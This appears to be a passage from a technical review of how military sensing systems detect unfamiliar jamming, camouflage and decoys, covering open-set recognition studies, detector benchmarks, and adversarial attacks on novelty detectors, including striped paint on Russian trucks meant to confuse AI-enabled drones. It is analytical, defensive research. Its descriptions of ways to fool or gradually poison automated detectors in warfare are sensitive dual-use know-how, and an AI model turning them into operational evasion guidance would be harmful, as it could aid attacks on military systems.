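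Delaying fire might also have saved the aircraft, since the inquiry judged that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had little training in recognising false alarms. MIT Technology Review reports that a US task force also described Patriot's operation as largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. If the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, the same delay could have killed the Patriot crew.

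## Jamming techniques the receiver has not met before

Jamming is the deliberate transmission of radio signals to disrupt receivers, including those used for radar, communications and satellite navigation. An operator can change a programmable jammer's signal by loading new software, so a list of known jamming types may soon be out of date.

Satellite navigation receivers are particularly easy to jam. The satellites are about 19,000 to 23,000 km above the Earth, so their signals arrive far weaker than those of a nearby jammer on the ground (Jiang, Ye et al., *ACSNet*, 2025).

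### Known kinds of jamming

Many detectors work on a time-frequency picture, which shows how strong each frequency is at each moment. With time running from left to right, the main kinds of jamming look roughly like this:

| Kind | What the jammer sends | Appearance in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Random signals across all or part of a band | A broad horizontal band |
| Tone | One or more steady frequencies | Thin horizontal lines |
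| Sweep | A frequency that moves steadily through a range | Slanted lines |
| Pulse | Short, strong bursts at regular intervals | Vertical stripes |
| Reactive | A signal only when someone else is transmitting | Energy that starts just after a transmission |
| False echo | A copy of the radar's own pulse | An extra pulse with a familiar shape |

False echoes are a special problem for novelty detection because they have the shape of normal echoes, and only their timing, strength or movement can reveal them. A radar calculates distance from the time its pulse takes to return, so a copy of the pulse that arrives one microsecond after the real echo looks like an object 150 metres further away. Satellite navigation is open to similar deception through spoofing (sending false satellite signals) and meaconing (rebroadcasting genuine ones).

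Software usually makes the picture with a short-time Fourier transform. It cuts the signal into short, overlapping segments and measures the frequencies in each:

S(m, ω) = Σ r[n] w[n − m] e^(−jωn)

Here r[n] is the n-th sample of the signal, w is a window that selects the segment at position m, and ω is the frequency. The brightness of each point is |S(m, ω)|².

Segment length determines which signal details remain visible in the picture. In *Conditional-Hierarchical Open-Set Deep Learning for Robust Radio Signals Intelligence*, Al-Jarrah and Alsusa (2026) used segments of 1,000 samples for drone signals recorded at 60 million samples per second. Each segment therefore covers 16.7 microseconds, and neighbouring frequencies in the picture are 60 kHz apart. Segments twice as long would separate frequencies 30 kHz apart but blur events shorter than 33 microseconds. If a new technique differs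 from a known one only in details that the picture blurs, no novelty score computed from that picture can distinguish the two.

Jammers can also combine signals. Jiang and colleagues simulated pairs of five basic types: single tone, multiple tones, partial-band noise, sweep and pulse. Of the ten possible pairs, they left out single tone with multiple tones, because it looks like multiple tones alone. They trained their network on the other nine as known classes. A classifier trained only on the five basic types might identify only the stronger signal in a combination.

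In *Analyzing and Characterizing Multi-Source Interference Effects at Jammertest Norway 2025*, Heublein, Cortés Vidal and colleagues (2026) instead use an object detector, a network that draws boxes around objects in images, to find each interfering signal in the picture. A second network then estimates the type, bandwidth and strength of each signal, so a new combination of known signals does not need its own label. They first trained the object detector on 20,000 artificial signal segments with marked Wi-Fi and Bluetooth transmissions, because few navigation recordings have such markings.

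### Three possible answers

A detector can report unfamiliar jamming in more or less detail:

| Answer | What it requires | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| "Something is wrong" | A description of normal operation | Changing frequency or switching to a backup |
| "Unknown jamming" | Labelled examples of the known types | Avoiding a countermeasure meant for another type, and saving the signal for analysts |
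| "New type number two" | A way to group unknown signals | Recognising the same technique when it returns, and collecting examples of it |

In *Co-Evolving Zero-Day Jamming*, Aissou, Chou and Kim (2026) argue that putting all unknown jamming into one class is not enough when several new techniques appear. "Zero-day" means that the receiver has no earlier examples of the technique. Telling the new techniques apart is useful only if the receiver can respond differently to each one. A radio that changes frequency whenever it detects any jamming only needs to know that jamming is present.

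### Detecting a disturbance without knowing its type

In *O-RAN-Native Jamming Detection Under Network Heterogeneity*, Gopal, Cintrón and Rouil (2026) compared a simple statistical detector with ten learned ones on a 5G test network. Their eight recordings cover about 25 hours and differ in the number of connected devices, the jammer's power and the length of its bursts. The detectors received nine measurements that the network already collects, such as signal strength.

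The simple detector combines three checks. One compares each reading with the median of the readings around it:

score = 0.6745 × |reading − median| / MAD

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the readings from their median. The check flags scores above 3. If the median signal strength is −90 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt) and the MAD is 1.5, a reading of −97 dBm scores 3.15 and is flagged. Another check flags jumps larger than 40% of a measurement's whole range. The last check counts the signal-strength measurements a device completes in each interval and raises an alarm if there are none, regardless of the other checks.

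The clearest difference appeared in a three-hour recording with jamming bursts of 10 to 30 seconds:

| Detector | Training data | Jamming detected | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple detector, default settings | None | 96% | 90% |
| Best conventional classifier | Earlier part of the same recording | 29% | 100% |
| Best neural network | Earlier part of the same recording | 47% | 99% |
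| Best conventional classifier | The seven other recordings | 98% | 99% |
| Best neural network | The seven other recordings | 99% | 97% |

Too little variety in three hours of data from one source is a more likely cause of the missed jamming than the new conditions Gopal and colleagues describe. The detectors that missed it had trained on the first 70% of the same recording, while those that had never seen the recording did well.

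An 18-hour recording gave the opposite result. The best conventional classifier's F1 score fell from 0.99 when trained on the same recording to 0.89 when trained on the others. The simple detector scored about 0.73 with its default settings. It caught at least 88% of the jamming in every recording, so that score implies that only about six in ten of its flags were correct. Tuning it on labelled data raised the score to about 0.88.

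False alarms are the main drawback of the simple detector. With its default settings, it flagged an average of 17.6% of undisturbed samples, compared with 2.2% for the best conventional classifiers. The longer recordings contain about one sample per second, so an hour without jamming would produce about 630 flagged samples, although the method merges neighbouring flags. The average results imply that nearly half of the samples contained jamming. If only 1% did, and the error rates stayed the same, about one in 19 flagged samples would contain jamming.

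The simple detector may also be slower in live use than the results suggest, because its median check uses a window centred on the current reading. With the 50-sample window that Gopal and colleagues mention, the check would have to wait about 25 seconds for later readings, which is as long as many of the bursts. The measurement count does not use that window and could react sooner.

These tests changed the strength and timing of the jamming, and Gopal and colleagues list no differences in its waveform. The tests therefore show how detectors perform on familiar interference under new conditions. The simple detector should also detect a new waveform that disturbs the same measurements, but it could not identify the waveform as new.

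### Rejecting unknown signals

A system that reports "unknown jamming" performs open-set recognition, which usually makes it somewhat less accurate on known signals. *Revolution of Wireless Signal Recognition for 6G* (2025) gives an example from general radio signals. A classifier that could not reject signals identified 94.5% of known signals when the signal was stronger than the noise. A version that could reject signals detected 95.5% of unknown ones but identified only 86% of known ones. This version gives each class a separate score between 0 and 1 and uses a threshold to reject signals. Unlike softmax values, these scores do not have to sum to one, so they can all be low at once.

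If rejecting an unknown signal counts as a correct answer, the second version gives more correct answers when unknowns make up more than about 8% of all signals. When unknowns are rarer, it is worth using only if mistaking an unknown signal for a known one does more harm than failing to identify a known one.

In *Class Information Guided Reconstruction for Automatic Modulation Open-Set Recognition*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tested how well a network rejects unfamiliar signals, using pulses from a real ground-to-air radar. The pulses were the radar's own waveforms, not jamming, but the task is the same. The network removes noise from a signal's time-frequency image, then reconstructs it once for each known class. The smallest reconstruction error is the novelty score. They set the threshold to reject 1% of the training signals.

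The next table shows the share of unknown signals that each method rejected. LFM signals sweep in frequency at a constant rate, NLFM signals sweep at a changing rate, and Barker and M15 are coded pulses.

| Unknown waveforms | OpenMax | Best other existing method | Reconstruction by class |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM | 88.6% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| NLFM | 90.4% | 97.2% | 99.0% |
| Barker | 80.4% | 92.8% | 99.6% |
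| M15 and Barker | 74.8% | 90.3% | 97.7% |
| LFM and NLFM | 92.5% | 97.5% | 99.5% |

The new method also identified at least 99.6% of known signals. But the signals were about 2,000 times as powerful as the noise (33 decibels), so the test was much easier than recognising a distant radar. In simulations with more noise than signal, the method confused two pairs of similar waveforms when one of each pair was unknown. At the highest noise level, its accuracy on known signals was 12.5 percentage points lower without the noise-removal step.

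Noise had an even larger effect in a study of the radio links between drones and their controllers. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* used a public dataset of signals from 24 types of drone and controller, plus background signals. The network learned 20 of these 25 classes, and the other five served as unknowns. The researchers generated artificial signals, selected those that the classifier misclassified, and used them to retrain only its final layer. They then used OpenMax to accept or reject each signal.

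| Version | Known signals identified | Unknown signals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Full network, noise removed | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Full network, noise left in | 94.6% | 65.0% |
| Small network, noise removed | 96.5% | 91.3% |

Leaving the noise in barely changed the results for known signals but made the detector miss a third of the unknown ones. As in Lee and Kim's radar study, tests on known classes alone would not have revealed the problem. The small network had 0.7 million adjustable parameters, compared with 206 million in the full one, and needed 14 milliseconds per signal instead of 54. It did nearly as well, so it may be the better choice for a portable receiver.

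The recording conditions were favourable. Some drones hovered indoors five metres from the receiver, and the others flew outdoors at close range. The researchers excluded recordings from medium and long range because some of the signals were too weak to use. They also tested only one set of five unknowns.

The full network recognised only 90.1% of background segments as background. Each segment lasts three milliseconds, so a receiver that checked continuously would misclassify about 33 background segments every second. It would need to combine many segments before raising an alarm.

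Al-Jarrah and Alsusa propose a classifier that identifies a signal in stages. It first determines whether the source is a drone or a ground transmitter. It then identifies the model of a drone, or distinguishes radar from communications if the source is on the ground. Finally, it determines whether a drone is hovering or flying, or identifies the exact ground waveform. Making each stage depend on the previous one raised the accuracy for one flying drone model from 41.5% to 86.2%. In a laboratory test, they sent eight kinds of ground signal by radio to a small receiver that ran the classifier.

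Al-Jarrah and Alsusa compute their novelty score with Gaussian mixture models, which describe the known data as several overlapping clouds. This is more flexible than the Mahalanobis distance, which uses a single cloud per class. One model uses the features, another uses the logits, and the system combines the two. They report no results on unknown signals, so there is no evidence yet that this works.

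The design also checks for novelty only at the start, before classifying in stages, so it labels a new drone only "unknown". Checking at each stage might allow the label "drone, unknown model", which would give an operator considerably more information.

### Opening new classes during operation

Grouping unknown signals is harder than rejecting them, because the system has no labels for them and the number of types is unknown. *Multi-task Open-set Radar Jamming Recognition Based on Convolutional Prototype Network* (2026) describes a network that rejects a signal based on its distance from typical examples of the known classes and its reconstruction error. The network later learns the new types while retraining on a few stored examples of the old ones, so that it can still recognize them.

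Aissou and colleagues designed a system that adds new classes while it is running. They tested it on a simulated radio link with 64 channels. For each frame of 100 time slots, the receiver records the average energy on each channel in each slot, which gives 6,400 numbers. The four known classes are undisturbed transmission and sequential, random and reactive jamming.

During training, a graph attention network learns to turn each frame into a list of features. It compares every cell in the frame with every other cell, which helps it find patterns that span distant channels and times. The system then averages the features of each class's training frames to get a centre for that class. It sets the class's radius to the largest distance from the centre among frames held back from training.

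In operation, the system makes two altered copies of each incoming frame, one shifted in time and one with added noise. It finds the nearest class centre for each copy and checks whether the copy lies within that class's radius. There are three possible results:

- If both copies fall within the same class, the system moves that class's centre slightly towards them.
- If both fall outside the radius of their nearest class, the system opens a new class centred halfway between them.
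- If the copies disagree, the system does not use the frame to update any class.

Requiring agreement prevents the system from creating a new class for a frame that looks new only because of slight noise. The network also keeps training during operation, partly on stored labelled frames, so that it still recognises the original classes.

The radius of a new class is half the distance between the two copies, which could be too small. Suppose there are two features, the nearest known class has its centre at (2, 0) and a radius of 1, and the copies of a new frame lie at (5.0, 0) and (5.2, 0). Both are outside the known class, so the system opens a new one at (5.1, 0) with a radius of 0.1. If the next frame from the same jammer produces copies at (5.3, 0) and (5.4, 0), they are 0.2 and 0.3 from the new centre, so the system would open another class and wrongly report a second new type.

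The update rule does not correct this, because it never changes a radius. It replaces a radius with the distance from the centre to the midpoint of the two copies only if that distance is larger. But a class accepts a frame only if both copies are within its radius, so their midpoint must be within it too. Continued training may pull similar frames closer together and reduce the problem. Aissou and colleagues do not report how many classes the system opened, and they describe no step that merges duplicates.

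With 99 held-back frames, an unaltered new frame of a known class would fall outside that class's radius about 1% of the time, by the same reasoning as in conformal methods. As with any threshold, this rate no longer holds once further training changes the network's features.

The published equations give the network the energy in each cell but not the cell's channel or time slot. If the network processes all cells in the same way, as the equations suggest, rearranging the cells does not change the averaged features, so the network could not distinguish a jammer that moves through the channels in order from one that uses the same channels at random. The software may include this position information, but anyone rebuilding the system would need to check.

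### The learning jammer as a test opponent

A developer who invents the unknown jamming for a test may choose a technique the detector happens to handle well. Aissou and colleagues instead simulated a jammer that learns by trial and error to disrupt the link without being noticed. The jammer has no direct access to the detector, but its reward rises as more messages fail and falls when the receiver appears to have detected it. The researchers trained three such jammers from different starting points and treated the behaviour each had learned as one unknown type.

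The comparison method was an open-set method for radar jamming published by Zhou, Cai, Peng and Guo in 2025. It combines OpenMax with a Siamese network, which measures how similar two signals are. Aissou and colleagues explain that the method learns new classes offline, from a collected batch of signals, and must be given the number of new classes in advance. *Intelligent Radar Jamming Recognition in Open Set Environment* by Zhou, Shang and colleagues (2022) had already applied OpenMax to radar jamming, alongside a model based on confidence scores, for cases with few training examples.

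Against the learning jammer, the new system had a detection probability of 0.86 to 0.92, depending on the signal-to-noise ratio. The older OpenMax-based method reached 0.68 to 0.76. The jammer gained reward when messages failed and lost it when it was detected. Its average reward was negative against the new system and positive against the older method.

This result is evidence that the system can detect unfamiliar jamming, but not that it can classify it correctly, because detection here means only that the receiver registered the presence of jamming. Aissou and colleagues do not report how often the system put frames from the same jammer in the same new class. They also do not report how often it flagged undisturbed frames, so the high detection probability might have come with many needless changes of frequency.

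The paper attributes the improvement partly to the graph attention network. However, the comparison method used the same network to produce its features, so the gain more likely comes from the new classes and the continued training. The comparison also applied a radar method to a communication link, so it does not show which method would work better on radar jamming.

The test was run entirely in simulation, with ideal assumptions about what the jammer can receive. Three learned behaviours are also a small sample, and they may be alike because the jammers had the same reward and choice of two waveforms and four power levels. The learning jammer would be a more convincing benchmark if other researchers varied these settings and reported false alarms as well as detections.

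### Recordings from the field

Most of the available field recordings concern satellite navigation. *Evaluation of (Un-)Supervised Machine Learning Methods for GNSS Interference Classification* (2025) describes two sets of recordings from German highways, where a monitoring station looks for trucks that carry jammers, and one from the Seetal Alps in Austria. According to the paper, new types of jammer can be expected to appear unpredictably, and no public reference data set was known for developing and testing interference-monitoring systems under real conditions.

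Heublein and colleagues have since published recordings from Jammertest 2025, an outdoor test campaign on the Norwegian island of Andøya. They recorded tones, sweeps and other jamming signals in two areas, sometimes from several transmitters at once, as well as spoofing and meaconing. They used two receivers in parallel, one with a single antenna and one with an array of four. The files include the times when each signal was active.

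Heublein and colleagues compared 17 kinds of network on the recordings. Accuracy was close to 99% when training and test data came from the same area, but it fell substantially when networks trained in one area were tested in the other. A novelty detector trained in one area could therefore flag a known jammer as new because the receiver had moved. They did not test the networks on a type of jamming left out of training, although their recordings would allow it.

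They also calculate how much a signal harms navigation, which does not require knowing its type. The calculation subtracts a recording without jamming from one with it, then measures how far the remaining signal overlaps with the satellite's frequencies. Ignoring losses in the receiver's filters, the effective signal quality is

1 / (1/q + J × κ)

where q is the ratio of satellite signal to noise without jamming, J is how many times stronger the jammer is than the satellite, and κ measures the overlap.

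For example, suppose q is 31,600 (45 decibels) and the jammer is 10,000 times stronger than the satellite signal. Quality falls by about 15 decibels if the overlap is 10⁻⁷, but by only about 1 decibel if it is 10⁻⁹. An operator who receives several "unknown jamming" flags could use this estimate to deal with the most harmful signal first, even if no one has identified it yet.

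## When the enemy chooses what the detector sees

Researchers usually test novelty detectors on unknown inputs that were not designed to defeat them. In war, an opponent can repaint a vehicle, build a decoy or alter a signal, watch what happens and try again. The learning jammer that Aissou and colleagues simulated was an adaptive adversary of this kind.

### Four aims

Suppose a perfect detector flags every input that differs from its training data and no others. The table shows how it would respond to four things an opponent might try.

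| Opponent's aim | Example | Perfect detector's response | What the opponent may still gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look unfamiliar | A truck in striped paint | Flags the truck | The system withholds the label "truck" |
| Look like something harmless or worthless | A launcher built to look like a civilian lorry | Has nothing to flag | The system reports a lorry |
| Cause too many flags | Hundreds of cheap, odd-looking objects | Flags every object | Operators stop checking |
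| Shift the baseline | Signals that become slightly stranger each day | Stops flagging what it has learned as normal | A later attack looks normal |

A vehicle that looks unfamiliar can escape attack because the detector correctly flags it as unknown. If a drone attacks only objects that its software identifies as trucks, it won't attack a truck flagged as "unknown". Without the detector, the classifier would have had to choose a known label and might have chosen "truck". The flag helps only if it prompts another step, such as a check by an operator or a second sensor.

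If an enemy disguises a launcher so well that it produces the same image as a lorry, no calculation on that image can tell the two apart. Operators would need other evidence, such as data from a different sensor or a report that no lorries use that road.

An opponent can also overload operators with objects that really are unfamiliar. An operator who checks 120 flags an hour would need more than four hours to check 500 painted boards, even though every flag would be correct. This could affect operators much as false alarms do, and a more accurate detector would not shorten the queue.

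An enemy can gradually shift what a detector accepts if the detector keeps learning from the inputs it accepts. Suppose it accepts signals within 3 units of its average, and each accepted signal moves the average 1% of the way towards that signal. A signal 2.9 units above the current average raises it by 0.029. After 100 such signals, the average has risen by 2.9, and the detector will accept a signal 5.8 units above the original average. The system that Aissou and colleagues built moves its class centres in a similar way, but they did not reward their jammer for shifting those centres.

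### Striped trucks in Ukraine

In late May 2026, pro-Russian bloggers began reporting that Russian military trucks had been painted in bold black-and-white patterns. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a repost of a France 24 report, quotes a Russian blogger as saying the paint was meant to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones. TWZ's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* describes at least two patterns on Ural and KAMAZ trucks, one with fairly straight stripes and one with leaf-like swirls. Both cover most of the outer surfaces, including the wheels. Some Russian drones now have similar paint, presumably to make them harder for Ukrainian interceptors to identify, according to Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a Spanish version of an article in The Economist.

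The paint appeared as Ukraine stepped up drone attacks on supply vehicles up to 200 km behind the front. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, reports that Ukraine's drones include the US-made Hornet. The Hornet's operator selects an object, which the software may have picked out, and the drone then completes the attack.

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI specialist at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", because they no longer look like the classifier's training images. He expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly. Developers would have to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of painted vehicles, and the Russians could then change the paint. The appearance of a second pattern fits this account, but does not show that the first had stopped working.

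A KAMAZ truck painted with stripes is a condition shift, because the vehicle type is known and only the paint is new. Ideally, the system would still identify it. A detector that flags anything unlike its training data would correctly flag the truck, but the truck might escape as a result.

The paint's effect depends largely on what the operator sees. The Ukrainian publication Defence Express, quoted in Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian article based on a report in The Telegraph, expects the paint to have little effect on a human operator. An operator using a thermal camera might not notice it. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that promotes military technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises drone strikes.

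The striped paint could have an effect even when a human must authorise each attack, because operators can authorise attacks only on objects they notice. TWZ suggests that the paint is meant to prevent detection while software searches for targets. An operator watching a single video feed would probably notice a striped truck, which is more conspicuous than a green one, but an operator who oversees several drones and looks only at the software's suggestions might never see a truck that the software missed.

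No public figures show whether the paint works. Vesti.bg cites the monitoring group Tochnyi's count of 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026, but does not say how many of the vehicles had striped paint. The painted trucks were first reported late that month, so most of these strikes probably came earlier. Judging the paint would also require knowing what share of all trucks had it. If 10 of 100 strikes hit striped trucks, that would suggest the paint works if half of all trucks had stripes, but not if only a tenth did.

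The closest measurements concern other kinds of camouflage. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a network to locate and name 15 types of military vehicle in photographs, using no camouflaged examples. They scored it by mean average precision (mAP), which reflects both correct naming and correct location and has a maximum of 100. On the seven types for which they had camouflaged test images, the score fell from 86.6 without camouflage to 56.8 with it. The vehicles were mostly still clearly visible, so the network's main difficulty was telling similar types apart.

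Foliage lowered the score by about 33 points and netting by 26. Multi-spectral camouflage, which is meant to hide a vehicle from the eye and from infrared and other sensors, lowered it by only 11. Stein and colleagues say this is because it changes the surface but leaves the shape largely intact. Paint also leaves the shape intact, so the 11-point drop may be the better guide to its effect, although bold stripes add misleading edges. The study did not measure novelty scores, so it does not show how often a detector would have flagged these vehicles.

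### Tyres and decoys

Russia had already tried to make aircraft look unfamiliar. From about August 2023, images showed bombers and strike aircraft with old tyres on their wings. TWZ suggested at the time that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles and drones that compare their camera's view with stored images. In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have difficulty identifying a plane with tyres on its wings. She gave no figures, and her remark does not show that the tyres protected any aircraft.

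The consequences of a flag depend on when it occurs. If software flags a parked bomber in a satellite image before an attack, an analyst can recognise the aircraft from its shape and location. A missile that cannot identify the bomber in its last seconds of flight may have no link to an analyst.

Decoys work by looking familiar. RFE/RL reports that Russia has painted outlines of submarines and aircraft on its bases to lure missiles onto empty concrete. If an outline matches the training images of a real aircraft, it will get a low novelty score, and the missile's software may confidently identify it as an aircraft. RFE/RL gives no count of missiles that the outlines diverted.

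A novelty detector may catch a crude decoy because it does not quite match anything in the training data. But an opponent who learns which decoys fail can build better ones, and a novelty score reveals less as the imitations improve. Radar or infrared could still expose a painted outline that looks perfect on camera, because it has no height or engine heat.

### Small crafted changes

An opponent can also make small changes to an input that exploit how a network calculates its output. Infobae mentions a plastic turtle, made at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2017, whose shell pattern led a computer to classify it as a rifle. Researchers have since tested such changes on systems meant to reject unknown inputs.

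*Adversarial Threats to Automatic Modulation Open Set Recognition in Wireless Networks* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies attacks on networks that identify a radio signal's modulation, the way the signal carries information. The attacks aimed to make the networks accept unknown signals as known. The study used simulated signals about 63 times as powerful as the noise, with eight known modulation types and three unknown ones.

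The table shows the share of unknown signals that each of four recognisers rejected, before and after the more effective of two attacks on it. CenterLoss trains a network to keep the features of each class close together. CGDL combines reconstruction with a statistical model of each class, and OpenGAN learns to separate known signals from artificial ones.

| Recogniser | Before the attack | After the attack |
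|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 23.3% | 1.3% |
| CenterLoss | 25.7% | 0% |
| CGDL | 33.3% | 11.5% |
| OpenGAN | 33.7% | 8.6% |

Even before the attacks, the recognisers missed 66% to 77% of the unknown signals, perhaps because some closely resembled known types, so the attacks removed a safeguard that was already weak. The AUROC fell below 0.5 for every recogniser except OpenMax, which started lower and fell less.

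These results are cause for concern, but they do not show that the attack would work over the air. Yang and colleagues altered the receiver's recording of the signal. A real opponent controls only the transmission, which distance, reflections and noise would change before it reached the receiver. The opponent would also need detailed knowledge of the network to match the strongest results.

Crafted changes can also make known inputs look unknown. An opponent could use this to stop the system from giving a correct label or to cause false alarms. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, tested both kinds of attack on classifiers of small photographs. They also proposed a defence called ROSS, which adds different random noise to 25 copies of each image and scores each copy. They expected the scores to vary more for unknown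 images than for known ones.

ROSS takes the median score and measures how far the other scores typically lie from it. Unlike the novelty scores above, a high score here means "known". If the median exceeds a threshold that 95% of known images pass, ROSS adds a bonus that is larger when the scores agree:

score = threshold + excess × (1 + 0.05 / spread)

Suppose the threshold is 5 and two images both have a median score of 6, so the excess is 1. If one image has a spread of 0.05 and the other 0.5, their final scores are 7 and 6.1, so ROSS can separate them despite their equal medians.

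The next table compares AUROC values when the attacker can change each pixel by at most 2 or 8 of its 255 brightness levels. The fDBD score measures how close an image is to the boundaries between known classes. PRO, an earlier method, changes an image to lower the classifier's confidence and uses the resulting confidence as its score.

| Score | Known made to look unknown, 2 levels | Unknown made to look known, 2 levels | Known made to look unknown, 8 levels | Unknown made to look known, 8 levels |
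|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax value | 0.684 | 0.578 | 0.279 | 0.038 |
| Highest softmax value with ROSS | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.523 | 0.527 |
| fDBD with PRO | 0.827 | 0.749 | 0.541 | 0.196 |
| fDBD with ROSS | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.591 | 0.588 |

An AUROC of 0.038 means that the detector scored the altered unknown image as more familiar than the known one in about 96% of pairs. PRO did slightly better than ROSS against the weaker attack on known images, but much worse against the stronger attack on unknown ones. Developers who test only one kind of attack could choose a detector that fails against the other.

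ROSS was a large improvement, but it still performed poorly under the stronger attacks. Even the best version accepted more than 80% of unknowns at a threshold that accepts 95% of known images. With 100 known classes instead of ten, no version had an AUROC above 0.45, which is worse than guessing. The attacks in these tests targeted the underlying score rather than the complete ROSS score, so an adaptive adversary who targeted the complete score might do more damage.

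### Training against attacks

Adversarial training means including attacked images in a network's training. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) uses it to stop a detector from treating altered known images as unknown. The method also favours network parameters around which small adjustments barely change the training loss, because adversarial training otherwise makes a stable solution hard to find.

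They compared it with ATD, an earlier defence that needs a large set of outliers, which their method does not. Their method reduced FPR95 by 14.9% with ten known classes and 17.7% with 100, averaged over five attacks and a test without any attack. This is good evidence that training can help. However, the average could improve even if one attack still succeeds, and an opponent would look for that attack.

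The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Department of the Air Force, is more sceptical, finding that existing defences target known attacks and are not effective against new ones. Li, Chang and Chen's results partly counter this, since training their detector on one kind of attack also helped it against others. But all these attacks made small changes to photographs, so the result does not extend to a new paint scheme or vehicle.

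Adversarial training may also affect which novelty score works best. *One Model, Many Behaviors* compared 21 scores on 56 versions of the same network and found that many performed worse when developers departed from ordinary training. Adversarial training was one of the four families of methods tested. Scores that used more of the network's internal features were generally less affected. Accuracy on known classes did not reliably predict detection performance, so developers who make a classifier more robust need to test the detector again.

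### Guarantees for limited changes

For some methods, developers can prove that no change below a fixed size will alter the result. For an image x that the detector correctly flags, such a guarantee has the form:

novelty score of (x + δ) > threshold, for every change δ of at most ε per pixel

The guarantee covers any attack within the limit, including those nobody has invented yet, so the protection isn't restricted to attacks in the training data. The evidence that ROSS resists attacks comes only from experiments, which is weaker than a proof.

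But changes to a real object can exceed the limit. If ε is 8 brightness levels, white paint that raises a dark green pixel from 40 to 230 changes it by 190 levels, almost 24 times the limit. Some methods instead allow any change within one limited region of an image. They might account for a sticker, but not for stripes over a whole truck or tyres spread across both wings of an aircraft.

Even a very large limit would not help the detector flag a new object, because the guarantee only extends the answer the detector has already given, whether or not that answer is right. If the detector correctly flags a new launcher, small changes to the image will not remove the flag. But if it accepts the launcher as a tank, a similar guarantee would mean that it also accepts slightly altered images of the launcher.

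The National Academies report that existing methods for providing guarantees apply only to restricted cases, tend to reduce performance and often require a great deal of computing power. They cite research in which a newer network design greatly reduced the performance loss and the computing power needed for changes within one region.

### Sensors of different kinds

Paint that confuses a camera may do little to an infrared image, particularly at longer infrared wavelengths, according to TWZ. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, told France 24 that stripes would offer very little protection if a drone relied mainly on heat. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, was more cautious. He said the paint might itself reduce a truck's heat signature, or the Russians might combine it with thermal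 camouflage, but neither he nor the other two sources cited a test.

How the system combines its sensors also matters. Suppose a camera identifies 50% of striped trucks and an infrared sensor identifies 90%. A painted outline of a truck fools the camera 80% of the time and the infrared sensor 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the results are:

| Rule for reporting a truck | Striped trucks found | Painted outlines reported as trucks |
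|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must identify it | 45% | 8% |
| Either sensor is enough | 95% | 82% |

Requiring both sensors to agree protects against decoys but helps striped trucks escape, while accepting a detection from either sensor catches more striped trucks but is more easily fooled by decoys. A better approach is to report disagreement as a separate result. If the infrared sensor identifies a truck and the camera flags something unknown, a painted truck is a plausible explanation. If the camera identifies a truck and the infrared sensor finds nothing, the object may be a decoy or a truck with a cold engine.

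### Hidden and varied detectors

Keeping a model secret makes it harder to craft changes that fool it. The National Academies found that research on attacks generally assumes unimpeded access to the model, which an enemy is unlikely to have if the military protects its systems properly. In the study by Yang and colleagues, attacks were much more effective when the attacker knew the recogniser. But some also worked against recognisers they had not been designed for, so secrecy provides only partial protection.

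The National Academies suggest that the Air Force consider "battle reserve" models, but report no test of them. The term appears to mean models that a military keeps out of ordinary use so that an opponent cannot study them. A reserve model could surprise an opponent once, but its advantage would shrink as the opponent observed it or captured equipment containing it. Developers could also vary the detector from one drone to the next, so that a pattern that defeats one might not defeat the others. This would help less if the detectors were all trained on the same images and shared the same weaknesses.

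Keeping a detector secret is less useful against an opponent who repaints vehicles. The opponent can guess, without access to the network, that its training data included few striped trucks. They can also learn by trial and error, for example by comparing losses among trucks with different patterns.

### Faster retraining

Retraining could turn the paint into a disadvantage. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told France 24 that Ukraine could update its algorithms once it had encountered enough painted trucks. TWZ says a drone could learn to hunt for the patterns, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. But if retraining takes ten days and the Russians change the paint every 30, the software will be out of date a third of the time, and if they change it at least every ten days, it will always be out of date.

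Developers may be able to prepare for camouflage before they have photographs of it. Stein and colleagues used image generators to add camouflage to ordinary photographs of vehicles, then trained the network on a mix of original and altered images. They also tried covering parts of the images with black bars. The table shows mAP scores on real photographs.

| Training images | No camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
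|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs only | 86.6 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| With black bars | 87.5 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| With generated camouflage | 87.7 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| With generated camouflage, after tuning the generator | 85.6 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

Training on generated camouflage raised the overall score for camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 69.9, recovering 44% of the loss. It did not improve recognition under multi-spectral camouflage until Stein and colleagues had tuned the generator on 14 real examples. Those 14 are not directly comparable with the thousands of images that Humphreys mentions, because the network itself then trained on 1,080 images from the tuned generator.

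The black bars raised the overall score to 62.6 although they look nothing like real camouflage. Training on varied obstructions may therefore give some protection against patterns nobody has predicted. This could weaken the cycle Humphreys describes, but Stein and colleagues did not test striped paint or measure how long a new pattern would remain effective.

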